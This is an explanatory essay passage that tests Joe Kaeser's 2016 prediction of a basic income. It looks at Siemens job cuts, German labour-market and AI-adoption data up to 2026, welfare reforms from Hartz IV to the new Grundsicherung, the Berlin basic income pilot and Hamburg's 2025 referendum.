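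Martin Schulz, the leader of the Social Democrats, called the cuts "anti-social", as Reuters reported in *German SPD leader spars with Siemens CEO over job cuts* (2017). Detlef Esslinger of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* thought a company with such a profit and a higher dividend should have more ideas than closing plants, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Siemens must have more ideas than closing plants* (2017). On 13 December the chairs of the Siemens works councils used Kaeser's talk of basic income to criticise him in an open letter to the founding family, published by IG Metall. They wrote that the company was sacrificing its staff to profit targets "without economic necessity".

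Siemens answered that the market for its turbines had collapsed. The world was expected to buy about 110 large gas turbines a year, while manufacturers could build about 400. Renewable energy was displacing fossil power stations. Mines, steelworks and shipyards were also ordering fewer large motors. The company had hired about 5,200 people in Germany in the previous financial year, had 3,200 vacancies, and promised to move or retrain as many affected employees as it could. Kaeser wrote in an open letter to Schulz that Siemens would cut 2,900 jobs in its German power plant division but hire around 16,000 people in Germany over the coming years, Clean Energy Wire reported in *Energiewende right in principle but badly managed* (2017).

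The charge of inconsistency is weaker than it sounds, because Kaeser could predict that economic change would cost people their jobs and lead a company that cut jobs without contradicting himself. The works councils had a better point about responsibility. Kaeser had said that society must provide for those left behind, but not what companies owed them, and now his very profitable company was creating some of the need for that support.

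The cuts are also poor evidence for his forecast about digital change, because the company attributed them to falling demand. Kaeser himself was inconsistent about the cause. In Davos in January 2018, according to Presseportal, he blamed the rise of renewables for the lack of orders but also attributed the loss of 3,000 jobs to the fourth industrial revolution. The cause made little difference to a fitter in Görlitz, and neither did 16,000 new jobs if they were in other cities and required other skills. A benefit reserved for people harmed by digitalization might have excluded that fitter, which is a practical reason to base support on need.

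Kaeser did not offer the workers in Görlitz a basic income. He met Saxony's prime minister, Michael Kretschmer, in December, and their joint statement said he had agreed to examine every option for the town, including a fund to help shape the digital transformation (Siemens, 2017). The company and its central works council reached an agreement the following September. Siemens (2018) then put the German cuts at about 2,900 jobs, down from 3,400. It still intended to close its Offenbach site and preferred to sell the one in Leipzig, but it kept Görlitz open as the world headquarters of its industrial steam turbine business, with about 170 fewer jobs.

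## What has happened to jobs and basic income in Germany since 2016?

Ten years after Kaeser's remark, Germany has no basic income, and technology has not put large numbers of people permanently out of work. This does not refute him, because he gave no date. His forecast would come true if people lost their jobs to digital change and could not find new ones, and the state responded with a payment that qualified as a basic income. It would look wrong if retraining got most of them back into work, or if the state managed with existing benefits. Ten years is long enough for a first check, since in the surviving paraphrase he said that people would "foreseeably" be left behind.

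### Employment and unemployment

In November 2016, the month of the Berlin summit, the Federal Employment Agency counted 2,532,000 unemployed people, or 5.7 per cent of the labour force. In November 2026 it counted 2,936,000, or 6.2 per cent, according to its *Arbeitsmarkt im November 2026* (2026). The number of unemployed people rose by about 400,000, but the rate rose by only half a percentage point because the labour force had grown. Total employment rose from roughly 43.5 million in 2016 to about 46 million in 2024.

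Long-term unemployment is a closer test of Kaeser's forecast, because he worried about people who would not catch up. In 2016, about a million people had been out of work for a year or more. The number fell to a little over 700,000 in 2019 and returned to around a million by 2025. If digital change had been steadily pushing people out of work permanently, the number should not have fallen by more than a quarter between 2016 and 2019.

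The labour market has weakened since then, but technology is only one possible cause. Energy prices jumped after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the economy shrank in 2023 and 2024. In November 2026 Daniel Terzenbach of the Bundesagentur für Arbeit said that a slight recovery had not revived the labour market.

Ageing makes the figures harder to interpret. Forecasters expected the number of people available for work to fall in 2026 for the first time, by about 40,000. When an engineer retires and nobody replaces her, employment falls even though no machine has displaced anyone. This may help explain why unemployment was fairly stable while employment was falling markedly, according to the headline of *Arbeitslosigkeit halbwegs stabil* (2026), a news report on the November figures.

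### AI and the first job

To separate technology from these other causes, researchers check whether the occupations most exposed to it do worse than the rest. The Institute for Employment Research (IAB), the Federal Employment Agency's research arm, published new findings on AI in October 2026. Its *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (2026) reports that AI has not been a "job killer" so far but increasingly affects people starting their careers. There has been no general slump in employment in the exposed occupations, but among young workers the link between AI and employment is negative and growing, though still small compared with the effect of the weak economy. Ketheeswaran (2026), in *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?*, called this an all-clear with reservations.

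The ifo Institute in Munich also found that career starters were suffering, according to the dpa report *Ersetzbar am Arbeitsplatz*. Companies that need to save money usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so newcomers suffer in any downturn, which makes it hard to tell how much of their trouble comes from AI.

*Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), from the Halle Institute for Economic Research (IWH), reported that vacancies had fallen more in technical, knowledge-based and creative occupations, where AI matters most, than in others. The number of software developers looking for work had risen since 2023, especially among the highly qualified. The institute's economists also could not say whether AI, other structural changes or the weak economy was responsible. They expected AI to transform work rather than eliminate it, with no mass displacement in the short term.

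Kaeser spoke of people who could no longer keep up, which suggests experienced workers with outdated skills. But a young programmer who cannot find a first job may have very up-to-date skills, so retraining, Kaeser's main answer from 2017, is a less obvious remedy for her. Unemployment insurance may not help her either, because it normally requires at least a year of contributions. Without it, she would have to rely on her family or the means-tested minimum income. If this trend grows, it will put pressure on the part of the welfare state closest to a basic income.

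The effects may also be small because many employers have barely started using AI. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026) reported in *Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI* that in 2025, 24 per cent of German establishments used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Another 9 per cent planned to, according to IWH. In a separate IAB survey, two thirds of establishments used no AI of any kind in the second half of 2025, and 88 per cent of those saw no suitable use for it. Larger companies adopt AI sooner, so the share of employees who work with it is probably higher than these figures suggest.

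AI systems can now do much office and software work, which Kaeser did not single out in his surviving quotations. German employers are not yet making full use of these systems, so it is still unclear whether his forecast about jobs will prove correct.

### The minimum income: looser, then stricter

Since 2016, Germany has loosened the conditions of its means-tested minimum income and then begun to tighten them again.

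Under the Hartz IV rules in force in 2016, a claimant who refused a reasonable job lost 30 per cent of the standard rate for three months. A second refusal within a year cost 60 per cent, and a third cost the whole payment, including rent. Claimants under 25 faced harsher rules. In November 2019 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the 60 per cent and total cuts in that form, because the state has to guarantee a minimum standard of living. The court accepted the duty to seek work and left open the possibility of a total cut when someone wilfully refuses a real job that would support them.

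In January 2023 the government of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats replaced Hartz IV with the Bürgergeld ("citizen's benefit"). The benefit was still means-tested, although its name sounds like a basic income. Claimants had to use every opportunity to end their need for help, take part in measures to get them into work, and use their labour to support themselves and their household, according to the notes to a 2025 Hamburg bill in the city's official gazette (*Amtlicher Anzeiger*, 2025).

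In 2024 the same government began tightening the rules by again allowing job centres to withdraw the whole standard rate for up to two months from people who persistently refused work. The coalition of Christian and Social Democrats that took office in 2025 went further with a "new Grundsicherung". Its cabinet approved the bill in December 2025, and most of the changes were due to take effect in July 2026.

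| | Hartz IV, 2016 | Bürgergeld, 2023 | Bill of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rate, single adult, per month | 404 euros | 502 euros (563 from 2024) | 563 euros |
| Savings | Low limit that rises with age | 40,000 euros exempt in the first year, then 15,000 | No first-year exemption, limit rises with age |
| Usual cut for breaking a duty | 30 per cent, then 60, then everything | 10 per cent, then 20, then 30 | 30 per cent at once |
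| Job or training first? | Job | Training can come first | Usually job |

Under the bill, people who refuse a job can lose the whole standard rate, and those who repeatedly miss appointments can lose their rent support as well. In the subtitle of his commentary *Neue Grundsicherung* (2025), Jürgen Schupp, a social researcher at the German Institute for Economic Research (DIW Berlin), places the reform on a narrow ridge between making demands and demanding too much.

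There is some evidence that sanctions work as intended. The IAB reported in November 2026 that people sanctioned by job centres moved into regular employment faster. Among people whose partners were sanctioned, only women took up work sooner on average. But finding work faster is not always better, since a displaced technician who takes the first available warehouse job no longer counts as unemployed but may never use her training again.

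If Kaeser meant more generous support that still came with conditions, the Bürgergeld comes closest to what he predicted. It paid more than Hartz IV, let recipients keep more of their savings and put more emphasis on training. But digital job losses had little to do with its introduction. The court's ruling and the Social Democrats' wish to move on from Hartz IV mattered more, and many employers were short of skilled staff at the time. The Bürgergeld was also partly reversed within three years, which suggests that Kaeser's "completely unavoidable" was too strong.

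Germany faced a sudden, large-scale loss of work during the pandemic. In April 2020 nearly six million employees were on short-time work, under which the Federal Employment Agency replaces part of the wages they lose. The government also made the minimum income easier to claim, but it did not introduce a basic income. Most of that work came back, which might not happen after a technological change, so the pandemic is better evidence of how the state tends to respond than of what it could do.

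### The basic income pilot

The best German evidence on unconditional payments comes from a trial that the association Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") ran with DIW Berlin and researchers from several universities. According to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, about 140,000 private donors funded payments of 1,200 euros a month to 122 people for three years from 2021.

More than two million people applied. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers narrowed them down to people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone, had a monthly income of 1,100 to 2,600 euros and had not been unemployed for more than a year. They sorted these people into groups of 32 with similar income, education, health and other characteristics, and drew two recipients at random from each group. The analysis compares 107 recipients with 1,580 people who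 received no payment.

Recipients did not withdraw from work. The share in employment changed by almost exactly the same amount in both groups, and the researchers could rule out a difference of more than about five percentage points either way. Weekly working hours rose by 1.4 among recipients and 2.8 among the others, so the payment reduced hours by an estimated 1.3 a week. This difference was not statistically significant, and the true effect could plausibly range from a cut of 3.3 hours to an increase of 0.6.

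About 3 per cent of recipients appear to have moved from full-time to part-time work. The state lost an estimated 94 euros a month per recipient in taxes and social contributions, or nearly 8 per cent of the payment, though this figure too could be due to chance. *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) also reported significantly better mental health and greater life satisfaction.

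These results are evidence against the fear that people with a basic income would stop working. They give less support to the hope that it would help people move to new work. Recipients spent less time looking for other jobs than the comparison group and changed employers no more often, although Bernhard and colleagues had expected more job changes. A small rise in training could have been due to chance.

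The pilot cannot show that a national basic income is necessary. Hardly any of the recipients were the people Kaeser had in mind, because the selection rules excluded the long-term unemployed and everyone over 40. The researchers found that 1,200 euros a month made people happier, but they did not compare the payment with retraining or a more generous minimum income, so the results don't show whether recipients needed this kind of help rather than another.

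The experiment also cannot show that such a scheme is affordable. Recipients kept paying ordinary taxes on their wages, whereas the national scheme whose cost was estimated earlier would need far higher ones. People may work almost as much as before when donors fund their basic income, but much less when their own taxes fund it. Recipients also knew that the money would stop after three years, which gave them a good reason not to give up a career.

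The trial was also too small to settle IG Metall's worry about wages. Recipients' net pay fell by a statistically insignificant 54 euros a month, probably because some of them worked less, and the researchers concluded that the money benefited recipients and not their employers. But a company wouldn't reset its pay scales because one employee had won a place in a trial, whereas it might if every employee received 1,200 euros from the state. Bernhard and colleagues accept that their findings could change under a national scheme and the taxes needed to fund it.

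### The Hamburg vote

Hamburg voted on 12 October 2025 on whether to hold a larger basic income trial. The city's constitutional court had stopped an earlier attempt in 2023 because of gaps and contradictions in the draft law. Under the new bill, printed in full in the *Amtlicher Anzeiger*, up to 2,000 residents would take part for three years, at a maximum cost of about 45.9 million euros.

The bill offered a guaranteed minimum from which the city would deduct other income, as in a negative income tax. In 2025 the minimum would have been 1,346 euros a month plus health insurance, according to Basic Income Today's *Voters in Hamburg, Germany decline to experiment with basic income by referendum*. In the bill's example, based on 2022 figures, a worker who took home more than about 2,000 euros a month would have received nothing. But participants would not have had to seek work, and the city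 would have ignored their savings and their partners' earnings.

The drafters wrote that their scheme contained only elements of an unconditional basic income, and acknowledged that the trial could not reproduce lifelong payments, higher taxes or effects on the whole economy. The scheme probably fits Kaeser's phrase "a kind of basic income" better than any other put to German voters since 2016, although the drafters wanted almost no conditions and Kaeser wanted strict ones.

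The proposal lost by 357,619 votes to 212,680, or 62.7 per cent to 37.3, on a turnout of 43.7 per cent (Statistisches Amt für Hamburg und Schleswig-Holstein, *Endgültige Ergebnisse der Volksentscheide*, 2025, final figures). It also needed 262,609 yes votes to pass and fell about 50,000 short. On the same day, 53.2 per cent approved a stricter climate law, so voters did not oppose all ambitious proposals.

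If Kaeser was predicting an unconditional basic income, Germany is no closer to one than it was in 2016. Parliament has tightened the duties of people who receive the minimum income, and voters in a large, fairly left-leaning city have rejected even a temporary trial. But most people who wanted work had it when they voted, and a long period of technological unemployment could change their minds.
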